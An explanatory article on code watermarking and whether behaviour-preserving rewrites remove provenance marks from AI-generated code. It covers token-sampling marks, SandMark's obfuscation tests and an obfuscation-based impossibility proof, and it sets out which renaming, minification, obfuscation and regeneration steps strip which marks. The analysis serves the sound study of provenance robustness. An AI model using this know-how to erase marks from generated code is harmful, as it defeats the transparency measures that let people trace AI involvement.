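# Do behaviour-preserving code transformations remove provenance marks from AI-generated code?

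## What code marks are and what transformations change

A code watermark, or mark for short, is a hidden signal in a computer program that lets someone with the right key work out where the program came from. Software owners took up the idea in the 1990s to prove that a copied program was theirs. AI companies now mark the text their models write, including code, so that people can check whether a model helped write it.

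Code is hard to mark durably because a programmer can rename every variable, rearrange the loops and delete the comments without changing what the program does. *Software Watermarking* (Collberg and Thomborson, 1999) formally defines a transformation as semantics-preserving if the program still accepts the same inputs and produces the same output for each of them. The program's internal workings may differ, so whether a mark survives depends on whether the transformation altered the part of the program that holds it.

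### Two procedures and a key

Chroni and Nikolopoulos (2011), in *Efficient Encoding of Watermark Numbers as Reducible Permutation Graphs*, write the marking of software as a pair of functions:

```
embed(P, w, k)  →  P′
extract(P′, k)  →  w
```

P is the program, w the mark (usually a number), k a secret key, and P′ the marked program, which should behave just as P did. Designers generally assume that an attacker knows the method, so secrecy depends on the key. Some detectors cannot read the mark back from the program. *Dynamic Graph-Based Software Watermarking* (Collberg, Thomborson and Townsend, 2004) allows for a weaker detector of this kind, which takes the program, the key and a suspected mark, and returns the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that the mark is present.

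Ownership marks fit this notation well because the owner has one finished program, adds the mark, checks that everything still works and ships it. The mark typically contains a copyright notice or a customer number (Bento, Boccardo and colleagues, 2013, *Towards a provably resilient scheme for graph-based watermarking*). *A Functional Taxonomy for Software Watermarking*, by Nagra, Thomborson and Collberg, separates authorship marks, which are the same in every copy, from fingerprinting marks, which differ from copy to copy so that the owner can trace a leak to a particular buyer.

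Most provenance marks are added as the model generates the code, so there is no original program P. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at many steps several tokens would do equally well. A token-sampling mark uses a secret key to influence which of them the model picks. In the best-known design, the green-list method, the key makes part of the vocabulary more likely at each step. Embedding takes a prompt and a key and returns new text that contains the mark. The AI company Anthropic explains in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that its version uses the key and a few preceding words to choose among the tokens. Its detector gives only a likelihood that the company's model Claude was involved, and the mark doesn't identify the user. According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, the watermark applies to all text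 from supported models, including text written in the programming tool Claude Code. Nobody first checks whether each snippet has good places for a mark.

Provenance marks can encode more than whether code is AI-generated. *SynMark* (Xu, Liu and Yin, 2026) spreads an eight-bit message over the tokens of generated code. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) rewrites code after the model has generated it to store a 24-bit identifier such as "gpt4". This is a transformation mark, which stores information in the choice between equivalent ways of writing the same code.

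### Where a mark can live

The example is a short Python function that returns how many numbers in a list are above a given limit.

```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    # count the readings above the limit
    total = 0
    for value in values:
        if value > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Comments and names are the easiest places to put a mark because they are there for human readers. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking (2023)* proposes hiding the mark in variable names. Choi and colleagues encode it in the style of a name, for example by choosing between `count_over` and `countOver`. With four styles to choose from, each variable carries two bits.

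Equivalent constructs offer more room for a mark. For example, `total += 1` can be written as `total = total + 1`, and `value > limit` as `limit < value`. Choi and colleagues use eight such pairs, encoding one bit at each place where a pair occurs. The order of code can also carry a mark. Two adjacent, independent statements can go in either order, which gives one bit. The branches of an m-way switch can go in m! orders, which gives log₂(m!) bits, or nearly 22 for ten branches. Collberg and Thomborson recount that IBM, in a court case against pirates who had copied the built-in code of its PC-AT computer, argued that the order in which the code saved and restored registers amounted to a signature.

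Short functions have few such places. The small prime-testing function that Choi and colleagues use as an illustration has about four, but their 24-bit identifier needs at least 32 bits with error correction. `count_over` has too few as well. Short code is also a problem for token-sampling marks, and Anthropic says that detection works poorly on small samples.

A program's structure can also contain a mark. The first published software watermark, from 1996, encoded a serial number in the order of a program's basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that run without a jump. Later schemes insert dummy code so that the map of possible paths through the program contains a chosen shape. Dynamic marks appear in memory only after the running program receives a secret sequence of inputs.

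The remaining place for a mark is the program's behaviour. For example, typing `about:mozilla` into the Netscape 4.0 browser made a fire-breathing creature appear, and an owner can use a hidden response like this as a mark. By definition, no semantics-preserving transformation removes it, because the response is part of what the program does. But people find these responses, and once they know the trigger, they can use ordinary debugging tools to locate the code that produces the response.

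Dynamic and behavioural marks need a program with enough execution states to hold them. *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* points out that code snippets generally have simple logic and too few of these states. `count_over`, for example, has one loop and one counter. A mark in a snippet from an AI model therefore mostly has to go in the text of the code.

### Four rewrites of one function

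All four versions below return the same answers as the original. The first uses new names throughout, including for the function, so calls to it would also need to be updated.

```python
def tally_high(readings, cutoff):
    # count the readings above the limit
    hits = 0
    for reading in readings:
        if reading > cutoff:
            hits += 1
    return hits
```

Restructuring replaces the loop and its counter with a single expression:

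```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    # count the readings above the limit
    return sum(1 for value in values if limit < value)
```

Dead code is code that never runs or whose result nothing uses. Here `spare` is never read, and the branch under `if False` never runs:

```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    # count the readings above the limit
    total = 0
    spare = limit * 2
    for value in values:
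        if value > limit:
            total += 1
        if False:
            total -= 1
    return total
```

Minification makes the file as small as possible. Web developers do it routinely so that pages load faster.

```python
def count_over(a,b):
 c=0
 for d in a:
  if d>b:c+=1
 return c
```

Many token-sampling marks depend on N-grams, which are runs of N consecutive tokens. The detector uses the key and the tokens just before each position to recompute which tokens were favoured there. If one of those preceding tokens has changed, the result no longer matches the one used during generation, even if the token at that position is intact. Not counting the comment and line breaks, the original function has 26 tokens and therefore 23 runs of four. The last column gives the number of those runs that remain in each version.

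| Version | Keeps | Loses | Runs of four left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed | Comment, layout, every construct, structure | All names | 0 of 23 |
| Restructured | Comment, function and parameter names | Loop statement, counter, `+=`, direction of the comparison | 6 of 23 |
| Padded with dead code | Everything in the original | Unbroken sequence at two points | 18 of 23 |
| Minified | Function name, constructs, structure | Comment, layout, all other names | 0 of 23 |

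By this count, renaming does the most damage of the four transformations, although it looks the mildest to a programmer. Ten of the 26 tokens are names, and the longest stretch without a name is three tokens. The exact figures would shift for a language model, which splits text somewhat differently from Python, and longer programs contain library names that a developer cannot freely change. By contrast, a mark in the choice between `+=` and its longer form survives renaming and minification but disappears in the restructured version, which no longer contains the line that held it.

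Choi and colleagues sort changes into four levels: formatting (spacing, comments, the order of imports), syntactic (renaming, dead code, reordered statements), structural (swapped comparisons, a loop turned into an expression) and algorithmic, where another language model rewrites the code from scratch. This ranking suits their mark, which does not depend on comments, but it would not suit every mark.

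### Attacks on marks

Collberg and Thomborson distinguish attacks by what the attacker knows and does. In a subtractive attack, the attacker finds at least roughly where the mark is and cuts it out. In an additive attack, the attacker inserts their own mark, which either overrides the original or makes it impossible to show which came first. In a collusive attack, several buyers compare their fingerprinted copies and use the differences to locate the fingerprints. This requires copies that differ only in their marks, but two answers from a language model usually differ in other ways too.

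A distortive attack requires the least knowledge. The attacker cannot find the mark, so they change the program throughout, accepting some loss of quality, in the hope that the owner can no longer read it. Bento and colleagues regard this as arguably the most important kind of attack, since cryptography and variation between copies can largely prevent additive and subtractive attacks. All four rewrites of `count_over` would be distortive attacks if someone made them to destroy a mark. So would obfuscation, which automatically rewrites code to make it hard to read without changing its behaviour.

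Chroni and Nikolopoulos add attacks on the detector, in which someone disables it or feeds it misleading inputs. Letting anyone submit code and get a yes or no also helps attackers, so Choi and colleagues leave detection to the provider. By contrast, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary European Union code from working groups under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann, commits its signatories to offering detection, mostly free of charge. It lets them restrict detectors for free-form text to verified experts, on the grounds that those detectors may give misleading results.

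### Measuring detection

The true-positive rate is the share of marked samples that a detector flags as marked, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked samples that it wrongly flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect true-positive rate. If a detector catches 90% of marked files and wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones, then among 1,000 files of which 100 are marked, it flags 90 correctly and 45 wrongly, so a third of the flagged files are unmarked. Long identifiers reduce false positives, because unmarked code would yield a particular 24-bit identifier by chance only about once in 17 million tries.

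Most detectors produce a score, and their true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the threshold the operator sets. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen marked sample scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor true-positive rate at the very low false-positive rates needed for, say, an accusation of cheating.

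For marks that carry a message, researchers report bit accuracy, the share of bits read back correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. Xu and colleagues measured 80.3% on untouched code from the model OpenCoder, an average of 77.6% after renaming, and 64.2% after random rewrites of loops, conditionals and similar constructs. Bit accuracy makes the mark look a little more reliable than it is. If bit errors were independent, 80% accuracy per bit would recover the full eight-bit message only about one time in six.

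### Ordinary editing and deliberate removal

People often rename, reformat and refactor generated code (restructure it to make it clearer) when they reuse it, as Xu and colleagues note, and outside records such as generation logs do not stay with the code. A developer doing this may not know a mark exists. They want readable code, so they will probably keep useful comments and stop once the code is clear. Someone who wants to remove the mark can apply many transformations and accept ugly code as long as the program runs. A given minifier has the same effect on a mark whoever runs it, but the two people differ in which transformations they choose and how far they take them.

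The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* makes a similar division. Signatories must make their marks robust to typical processing, which for text includes word substitution, inserted or deleted characters, paraphrase and translation. They must separately assess the marks' resilience to malicious behaviour such as removal and regeneration. None of the typical operations listed is specific to program code, though renaming a variable is similar to word substitution.

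Researchers also have to decide how determined an attacker to plan for. In 2004 Collberg and colleagues acknowledged that an adversary could study what a program does and rewrite it completely without the mark, but they did not consider this "a reasonable attack". That was fair when a person had to do the rewriting, but a language model can now rewrite a short function in seconds. Choi and colleagues treat such regeneration as an attack that no mark of their type can survive, and Xu and colleagues exclude it from their tests. Robustness figures from both periods therefore often don't cover complete rewriting, which has become easy.

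### When a result carries over

Nagra and colleagues call a mark legible after a transformation if the detector recovers the same mark from the transformed program as from the original. A marking method is robust over a set of transformations if its marks stay legible after each transformation in the set, so a claim of robustness has to specify the set.

The older literature contains many findings that a certain transformation destroyed an ownership mark, or failed to. A finding that a mark was destroyed applies to a provenance mark only if the same transformation changes the part of the program that carries it. Splitting a program's basic blocks destroys a serial number stored in their order, but it need not change any comments. Findings that a mark survived are no easier to transfer. Collberg and Thomborson expected ordinary optimisation and obfuscation to leave a mark in linked memory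 structures intact, but that doesn't show that a mark that needs four tokens in a row would survive. Choi and colleagues rank deleting comments as a formatting change, and it doesn't affect their mark. Anthropic, however, names comments as a place where its watermark can act within code, so deleting them removes whatever part of the signal they carry.

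## SandMark: ownership marks tested against obfuscators

A group at the University of Arizona built SandMark, a research toolkit, in the early 2000s to measure how well software protection works. It can hide ownership marks in Java programs by many methods, and it includes dozens of obfuscators to run on the marked copies. In *Sandmark—A Tool for Software Protection Research*, Collberg, Myles and Huntwork (2003) complained that most papers on software marks neither tested them against attacks nor said what a reasonable attack would be.

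SandMark works on bytecode, the instructions that a Java compiler produces and a Java virtual machine runs. Bytecode is so close to source code that an attacker can read and rewrite it fairly easily. According to Collberg and colleagues, by 2004 SandMark contained fourteen marking methods, about forty obfuscators and an optimiser.

The main threat considered in SandMark's design is a class attack, in which a tool strips a given kind of mark from every program without anyone having to read the code. By SandMark's standard, a mark is good enough if removing it makes the program much slower or breaks it. Evaluating a mark therefore requires measuring both how often it survives and whether the stripped program still works and runs fast enough to be useful.

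SandMark has dynamic marks and also static ones, which sit in the program file itself.

### Three ways to mark a program file

The 1996 mark, which comes from a Microsoft patent by Davidson and Myhrvold, is stored in the order of basic blocks. Suppose a method (Java's word for a function) has three blocks, A, B and C. The file can hold them in six orders: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA. If the owner numbers these 0 to 5, they can store the number 4 by choosing CAB. The marking tool then repairs the jumps between blocks so that the computer still executes A, B and C in the original order.

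The patent explained how to add the mark but not how to read it. Hamilton and Danicic, in *An Evaluation of the Resilience of Static Java Bytecode Watermarks*, describe the method the SandMark team devised for reading it, which requires the unmarked original. The tool matches each block in the marked program to a block in the original, then compares the order of the blocks in the two programs to work out the number. This only works if no two blocks in a method are alike, so the tool pads duplicates with instructions that do nothing.

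Qu and Potkonjak put the mark in register allocation. A Java method keeps its local variables in numbered slots, and two variables can share a slot if the program never needs both at once. To assign slots, a compiler can draw a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two whose periods of use overlap, then give joined nodes different slots. Embedding the mark adds edges to this graph. If `x` and `y` are never in use together, the compiler might put both in slot 3, but an added edge between them forces `y` into another slot, such as slot 4. This unnecessary separation encodes information without changing how the program behaves.

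Hamilton and Danicic explain that the original version has a serious flaw, because two different messages can produce the same marked graph, so the owner cannot be sure which one was there. Myles and Collberg wrote a corrected version for SandMark, which uses only groups of three variables that it can reassign without disturbing the others. They found that its marks held very little data and did not survive simple obfuscation, although they were hard to spot. Collberg and colleagues add that marks of this kind typically don't survive even decompiling and recompiling.

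The third method, by Venkatesan, Vazirani and Sinha (2001), hides a small graph in the program's control-flow graph, whose nodes are basic blocks and whose edges are the possible jumps between them. The marking tool turns the owner's number into the small graph, writes dummy code with that control flow, and adds jumps between the dummy code and the real program. Opaque predicates guard these jumps. They are tests whose outcome the programmer knows but an analysis tool cannot easily work out, so the analysis tool can't identify the dummy code as useless. The jumps connect random points because an attacker could otherwise look for a region with only a few edges to the rest of the program and remove it.

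To read the mark, the owner has to find the dummy blocks, so the marking tool labels them. SandMark's version splits a long number into overlapping pieces and stores them in several small graphs, so the owner can recover the number even after losing some pieces.

### How graph codes correct a few damaged edges

The small graph has to resemble ordinary control flow, and it should still be readable after minor damage. SandMark uses a family called reducible permutation graphs. Chroni and Nikolopoulos later designed a version that is simple enough to work out by hand. These are the steps for the number 5, in the form that Bento and colleagues give:

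1. Write 5 in binary, 101. Put three 1s in front, then the same digits flipped (010), then a 0. The result is 1110100.
2. List the positions of the 0s in ascending order, followed by the positions of the 1s in descending order: 4, 6, 7, 5, 3, 2, 1.
3. Pair the first with the last, the second with the second last, and so on: 4 with 1, 6 with 2, 7 with 3. The 5 is left alone. Now write a new list in which each number stands in the place given by its partner: 4, 6, 7, 1, 5, 2, 3.
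4. Draw nodes 0 to 8. From each of the numbers 1 to 7, draw an edge to the nearest larger number on its left in the new list, or to node 8 if there is none.

A chain of edges from 8 down to 0 completes the graph and fixes the numbering of the nodes. The upward edges from step 4 encode the number. The table lists these edges for every three-bit number that starts with 1.

| Number | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 | From 5 | From 6 | From 7 |
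|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (100) | 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 (101) | 7 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 (110) | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| 7 (111) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Nodes 4, 5 and 6 give the binary digits directly. An edge to node 8 means 1 and any other edge means 0. The other nodes provide redundancy. If an attacker deletes the upward edges from nodes 5 and 6 in the graph for 5, the second and third digits are lost. But node 2 still points to node 5, which happens in no other row, so the reader can restore the missing edges.

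This always works for two missing upward edges in the table, because any two rows differ in at least three places. Bento and colleagues proved that larger graphs can also always be recovered when two edges are missing, and gave a fast procedure for doing so. In *Characterizing Watermark Numbers encoded as Reducible Permutation Graphs against Malicious Attacks*, Mpanti, Nikolopoulos and Palios (2018) showed that an attacker has to redirect at least three edges to turn one valid mark into another. Three can be enough if the number has two or more 0s between its first and last binary digits, but 495 (binary 111101111) takes seven.

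These theorems about graphs cover an attacker who makes a few changes. An obfuscator that adds a branch to every method makes far more, and it adds nodes as well as edges. So an owner can't use the theorems to predict how well the mark will survive real tools.

### Tests on sixty Java programs

Hamilton and Danicic (2010), in *An Evaluation of Static Java Bytecode Watermarking*, tried 14 static marks on 60 programs. Twelve marks came from SandMark and two from the commercial products Allatori and DashO. The programs were add-ons for the text editor jEdit, written by different people. They were small, averaging 30 kilobytes, because larger files tended to crash SandMark's obfuscators or take extremely long to mark. Hamilton and Danicic applied 36 obfuscations and one optimiser, ProGuard, to the marked programs one at a time, and finally two combinations.

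Many marks failed before anyone attacked them. Of 840 attempts, 671 produced a marked file, and the mark was readable in only 588 of those. The register-allocation mark did worst. It was added to only one program, because most were too small for it, and it was unreadable there. The test therefore doesn't measure how well that mark survives an attack.

The table shows how many of the 60 programs still had a readable mark after some of the transformations. "Tests inserted" means the obfuscator added opaque predicates, and "integers wrapped" means it turned plain integer variables into objects.

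| Where the mark is | Before attack | Variables renamed | Tests inserted | Integers wrapped | ProGuard | Second combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of basic blocks | 15 | 15 | 15 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Added control-flow subgraph | 47 | 47 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions of a dummy method | 58 | 58 | 7 | 44 | 7 | 0 |
| Frequencies of instructions | 46 | 45 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A dummy sum | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
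| Types of dummy variables | 51 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 1 | 0 |
| Cases of a dummy switch | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Names of a dummy method and field | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 1 |
| An unused text constant | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 52 |

Most entries are close to either the starting figure or zero, because a transformation usually either misses what the reader uses or alters it in nearly every copy. Renaming variables, for example, doesn't change the order of blocks or the control-flow graph, but it removed every dummy-sum mark. These marks hide a number such as 574 as `451 + 123`. The two numbers were still in the program, but Hamilton and Danicic explain that the reader could no longer tell which variables were fake, so a better reader might have recovered some of these marks.

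The subgraph's results fit its design. One obfuscator reverses the conditions of branches, which swaps the two edges leaving a block. Reducible permutation graphs can tolerate this, and all 47 marks survived. Inserting opaque predicates adds blocks and edges throughout the program, and only one mark survived. Another obfuscator adds jumps into the middle of loops, and it removed all 47 marks because the graph code depends on each loop having a single entry. Hamilton and Danicic report that in earlier tests on SandMark's version, the mark survived as long as fewer than about half of the program's blocks changed. That is much better than tolerating two changed edges, but an attacker who obfuscates the whole program can change well over half of the blocks without knowing where the mark is.

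Collberg and colleagues had called the block-order mark trivial to attack, since anyone can shuffle the blocks again. In these tests, transformations that changed the blocks' contents also made marks unreadable. Reassigning the local variables to different slots left 2 of 15 marks readable, and wrapping integers left 4. SandMark's reader matches blocks against the original program, so it probably could not match the altered ones, whatever their order.

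The instruction-frequency mark, by Stern and co-authors, spreads a faint statistical signal over the whole program by replacing short instruction sequences with equivalent ones, so that certain sequences become more or less common. Collberg and Sahoo (2005), in *Software watermarking in the frequency domain*, implemented it in SandMark. According to Hamilton and Danicic, they found that it can survive many changes to classes, fields and method signatures. Likewise, 45 of 46 marks survived variable renaming in the larger test. But anything that adds or replaces instructions throughout the program changes the frequencies. Only 22 marks were readable after random dead code was added, and none were after integers were wrapped.

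ProGuard removed more marks overall than any of the obfuscators, although developers use it to make programs smaller and faster. Only 142 of the 588 marks remained after it, and 117 of these were text constants, method and field names, or DashO's marks. At least 55 of the 59 copies of the dummy-switch mark survived each of the 36 obfuscations, but only one survived ProGuard. ProGuard also left only one of the 60 copies of Allatori's mark, a series of instructions that put numbers on the program's working stack and take them off again. Hamilton and Danicic attribute that to the removal of dead code. Many static marks consist of useless code, which an optimiser looks for, whereas an obfuscator often adds such code and has no reason to remove it. A developer could therefore erase such a mark in a routine build.

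DashO's mark showed the reverse pattern. ProGuard left it intact in all 22 programs where it was readable, but many of the obfuscators removed it from all 22. DashO renames the program's classes and adds some code to each.

Hamilton and Danicic then ran several of the more effective transformations together with ProGuard. The first combination left 71 marks and the second left 53. Of these 53, 52 were text constants, and the other was in a program that crashed the obfuscators. A text constant is about the simplest mark there is. SandMark adds a line of text to the program's table of constants, and nothing ever uses it. These marks outlasted far more elaborate ones because none of the 37 transformations deleted unused constants. Hamilton and Danicic point out that a simple analysis could find and remove them, but did not run one.

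The figures somewhat overstate how many marks the transformations destroyed, because they count missing files as lost marks. The tools produced only 23,626 of the expected 26,169 transformed files. But the missing 10% can't explain a fall from 59 to one, and Hamilton and Danicic's conclusion that none of the 14 marks is resilient seems fair. They left performance for later work, so it is unclear how fast the stripped programs were.

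### A graph that exists only in memory

Collberg and Thomborson's dynamic mark from 1999 is a set of objects in memory that point to each other. The program file stores the code that builds the mark rather than the mark itself. To read the mark, the owner runs the program with the secret inputs and inspects its memory.

A small number is easy to encode in this way. In one of SandMark's formats, the objects form a ring, and each has a second pointer that stands for a digit. An empty pointer means 0, a pointer to the object itself means 1, a pointer to the next object means 2, and so on around the ring. Three objects give three digits from 0 to 3, which is enough for any number up to 63. The number 27 is 123 in base 4 (16 + 8 + 3), so the objects need the digits 1, 2 and 3. SandMark generates Java, but in Python the code would look like this:

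```python
a, b, c = Node(), Node(), Node()
a.next, b.next, c.next = b, c, a     # the ring
a.data, b.data, c.data = a, c, b     # the digits 1, 2 and 3
```

The first object points to itself, the second to the one after it, and the third to the one after that, which is `b` again. An obfuscator can rename the variables, move the lines to other functions or surround them with dead code, and the program will still create three objects linked in the same way. Automatic tools will also struggle to find and break the links, because it is hard to tell from code alone which pointers lead to the same object.

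Marking a program takes some work from the owner. Collberg and colleagues describe four steps:

1. The owner adds markers to the source code at places that depend on what the user enters. They have to avoid code whose behaviour varies with timing or random numbers, because the same inputs must always reach the same markers.
2. The owner runs the program with the secret inputs, and SandMark records which markers the run passes.
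3. SandMark turns the number into a graph, divides it into pieces and puts the code for each piece at one of the recorded places. It then deletes the remaining markers.
4. To read the mark later, the owner enters the same inputs while SandMark watches the program through a debugger. It checks the most recently created objects first, since the graph should have only just been finished.

The toy example is a program that prints "Hello" followed by whatever word the user supplies. It builds the full graph only when the word is "World". Building the graph does not change the output, so a user who happens to type "World" will not notice it.

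Palsberg, Krishnaswamy and colleagues built the first working version of the idea, described in *Experience with Software Watermarking*. It had no secret input and always built the graph. SandMark's version uses a secret input. Collberg and colleagues tested it against the toolkit's own obfuscators, and only one of about forty prevented them from reading the mark. The optimiser had no effect on the mark.

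That is a far better result than any of the static marks achieved, but it is weaker than the number forty suggests, because most of these tools rewrite instructions, methods and classes and don't alter the links between objects. The tool that succeeded, the node splitter, was made for this purpose. It breaks every linked object in two and joins the halves with a new pointer, so the reader finds a graph with extra nodes and can't decode it. Collberg and colleagues also didn't give survival rates over a set of programs, whereas Hamilton and Danicic did for the static marks.

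The node splitter works on every linked structure in the program because the attacker doesn't know which of them is the mark. Splitting everything twice made one standard test program 16% slower and another 286% slower. An attacker could accept the first slowdown but probably not the second. Collberg and colleagues concede that one or two rounds would do little harm to many programs.

Their defence replaces each node with a ring of three nodes and each edge with a chain of three edges. The program that reads the mark shrinks every ring back to a single node and every chain to a single edge, which also removes any extra pieces the attacker has added. They report that this restores the mark, but the defence takes about seven times as much code and nine times as much memory for each bit.

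They discuss other attacks too, such as adding false pointers to objects or changing the order of an object's fields. If the fields have been reordered, the reader can try every order. In the graph for 27, only one order makes sense, because the `data` pointers do not form a ring. They also suggest that the program could inspect its own object types while it runs and stop if those types have changed. They had not built this check and expected it to look suspicious in most programs.

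Khiyal, Khan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating Effectiveness of Tamper-proofing on Dynamic Graph Software Watermarks*, ran a smaller test from outside the Arizona group. They marked several medium-sized programs with SandMark and applied five transformations. Four of them (reordering instructions, splitting classes, duplicating variables and adding fake fields) had no effect on the marked programs. The fifth, which reassigns local variables to slots, stopped the programs from running, so it would not help an attacker. Hamilton and Danicic used the same version of SandMark, so some of the block-order marks they counted as lost to this transformation may have been in broken programs.

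Khiyal and colleagues mainly wanted to make the mark dangerous to remove. They replaced constants in the program with function calls that calculate the same values from the mark's graph, so anyone who damages the graph also changes the program's results. In the smallest program they list, this increased code size from 2.6 to 13.6 kilobytes, memory use by 38% and running time by 14%. It also made class splitting a bigger problem, because splitting now affected all the protected programs, which it hadn't done before.

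### Marks in branches and calls

In *Dynamic Path-Based Software Watermarking* (2004), Collberg, Carter and colleagues put the mark in the sequence of branches that a program takes. Each time a running program reaches an `if` or the test at the top of a loop, it goes one of two ways. The secret input determines this sequence of choices, and the owner can add branches so that part of it spells out the mark. The researchers proposed the method because straightforward behaviour-preserving transformations destroy most earlier marks. They argue that its main advantage is allowing error correction and tamper-proofing.

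Renaming variables and reordering independent statements should not affect a path-based mark, since the program still takes the same sequence of branches. An obfuscator that inserts new branches along the secret path adds to that sequence. The mark then survives only if error correction can recover it or enough stretches of the sequence remain unbroken. The path-based mark, although dynamic, is therefore exposed to some of the same obfuscators as the added subgraph, which is static.

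In *WaterRPG*, Chionis, Chroni and Nikolopoulos (2014) use function calls instead. They change which functions call which, so that the calls made on the secret input form a reducible permutation graph. They tested this on Java games and report that the marks withstand several obfuscation and optimisation attacks. The obvious threat is inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the called function. Each inlined call removes an edge from the graph, and Chroni and Nikolopoulos's encoding guarantees recovery from only two missing edges.

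A secret input alone does not make a mark robust. Arboit proposed hiding a mark in the constants of opaque predicates, and Myles and Collberg built both a static and a dynamic version. Hamilton and Danicic report that the dynamic version was only slightly stronger and that distortive attacks defeated both. The graph in memory probably does better because few obfuscators rearrange the links between objects, and doing so throughout a program can slow it down a lot.

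### What the marks cost

Marks make programs larger and slower, and a mark that stands out is easier to remove by hand. Hamilton and Danicic collected figures for the static marks from earlier studies, and Collberg and colleagues measured the mark stored as a graph in memory. The studies used different programs and methods, so the rows in this table are only roughly comparable.

| Mark | Added size | Effect on speed | How well hidden |
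|---|---|---|---|
| Order of basic blocks | 9% to 24% | From 14% slower to 2% faster | Poorly: unusually many jumps |
| Added subgraph, up to 150 bits | 40% to 75% | Up to 36% slower | Poorly: far too much arithmetic |
| Graph in memory | 5 to 21 bytes of code per bit, plus 77 to 150 bytes | A "real but not impractical" slowdown | Well in 395 of 622 programs, for 32 bits |

The subgraph mark adds the most overhead of the three and is easy to find. About 20% of the instructions in its dummy blocks do arithmetic, compared with 1% in normal Java methods. The block-order mark adds less overhead, but ordinary compilers don't scatter blocks around a file, so a high proportion of jump instructions points to the marked method. The register-allocation mark is hard to spot, but as the jEdit tests showed, there may be no room for it.

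The graph in memory takes 5 to 21 bytes of code per bit of the mark, depending on how its format trades capacity against protection. The ring of digits is the most compact format. Reducible permutation graphs need about 12 bytes per bit, but they can correct one wrong pointer and still work if the attacker swaps each object's fields. A third format, based on trees, needs 21 bytes and also survives swapped fields. A 64-bit mark never took more than 1.3 kilobytes of memory in any format. Only the defence against node splitting adds much overhead.

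The figure for concealment needs some caution because it comes from simulated marking and depends on a limit that Collberg and colleagues chose themselves. They collected 622 Java programs from the internet and listed the short instruction sequences in each. To simulate marking, they added the mark's sequences to each program's list. They counted the mark as well hidden if sequences new to the program made up less than 10% of all the kinds of sequence in the marked version. An attacker could also look for other signs. For example, a graph would be conspicuous in programs that mostly do numerical work, because they create few linked objects.

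An attacker can also defeat the graph in memory without an obfuscator. The mark covers an application as a whole, so a thief who takes only a valuable module may leave behind the code that builds the graph. Collberg and colleagues note that an owner can repeat a static mark in every module, but distortive attacks easily remove static marks.

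## Why an ideal obfuscator would remove any mark that leaves behaviour unchanged

The SandMark results depended on which tools the kit contained. Cryptographers have asked more generally whether a mark can resist every efficient attacker who has to keep the program working. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues showed in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001, expanded journal version 2012) that if a certain kind of ideal obfuscator exists, it removes any mark that leaves the program's behaviour exactly as it was.

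### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The paper is better known for proving that another kind of obfuscator is impossible. This kind would turn any program into a "virtual black box", from which nobody could efficiently learn more than they could by running it. Barak and colleagues constructed programs that no obfuscator can protect in this way. Anyone who has the code of a working version of one of these programs, however scrambled, can recover the original source code, while someone who can only run the program learns almost nothing about that source code.

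They also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which this result doesn't rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator O turns a program into another that computes the same function and is not vastly larger. If two programs C₁ and C₂ compute the same function and have the same size k, no efficient test A can tell their obfuscated versions apart:

```
| Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1] |  ≤  α(k)
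```

A is any reasonably fast program that reads O's output and answers 1 or 0, and α(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², or any other inverse power of k as k grows. Barak and colleagues state this for circuits, networks of logic gates with a fixed number of input bits. Two circuits compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input.

A very slow obfuscator of this kind could go through all circuits of the given size in alphabetical order and return the first one that computes the right function. It would return the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so there would be no difference left to detect. This is an extreme form of normalisation, which rewrites all equivalent forms of a piece of code into one standard form. The search is infeasible in practice. The minified version of `count_over` has 62 characters, and there are about 10¹²³ texts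 of that length. Python functions also accept lists of any length, so nobody could confirm that two of them are equivalent by trying every input.

Cryptographers proposed the first efficient candidate for all circuits in 2013. The constructions known so far are much too slow for everyday software.

### The proof, step by step

Let P be the original program, k the owner's secret key and P′ the marked program, as before.

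1. The attacker runs the obfuscator on P′ and gets O(P′), which still does what P did. This takes neither the key nor the original.
2. For comparison, imagine adding useless parts to P until it is as large as P′. Call the result Q. The attacker never has to build Q, which appears only in the proof.
3. P′ and Q compute the same function, since neither the mark nor the padding changed any output. They also have the same size. By definition, no efficient test can tell O(P′) from O(Q).
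4. The owner's detector, with the key built in, is an efficient test. It must therefore flag O(P′) about as often as it flags O(Q).
5. Q has nothing to do with the key, so O(Q) is simply another unmarked program. The detector flags it only at its false-positive rate, and the same now goes for O(P′).

Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of obfuscated unmarked programs and catches 10% of obfuscated marked ones. Anyone holding the key could then use the detector to tell the two groups apart with an advantage of 9.9 percentage points. An indistinguishability obfuscator rules this out except for small programs, where α(k) may still be large.

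To meet the equal-size premise, Barak and colleagues require the size of the marked program to depend only on the size of the original (in their setting, the key and the message are as long as the program). Otherwise, an owner could store a number in the program's length, and an obfuscator that produces longer outputs for longer inputs might preserve that number.

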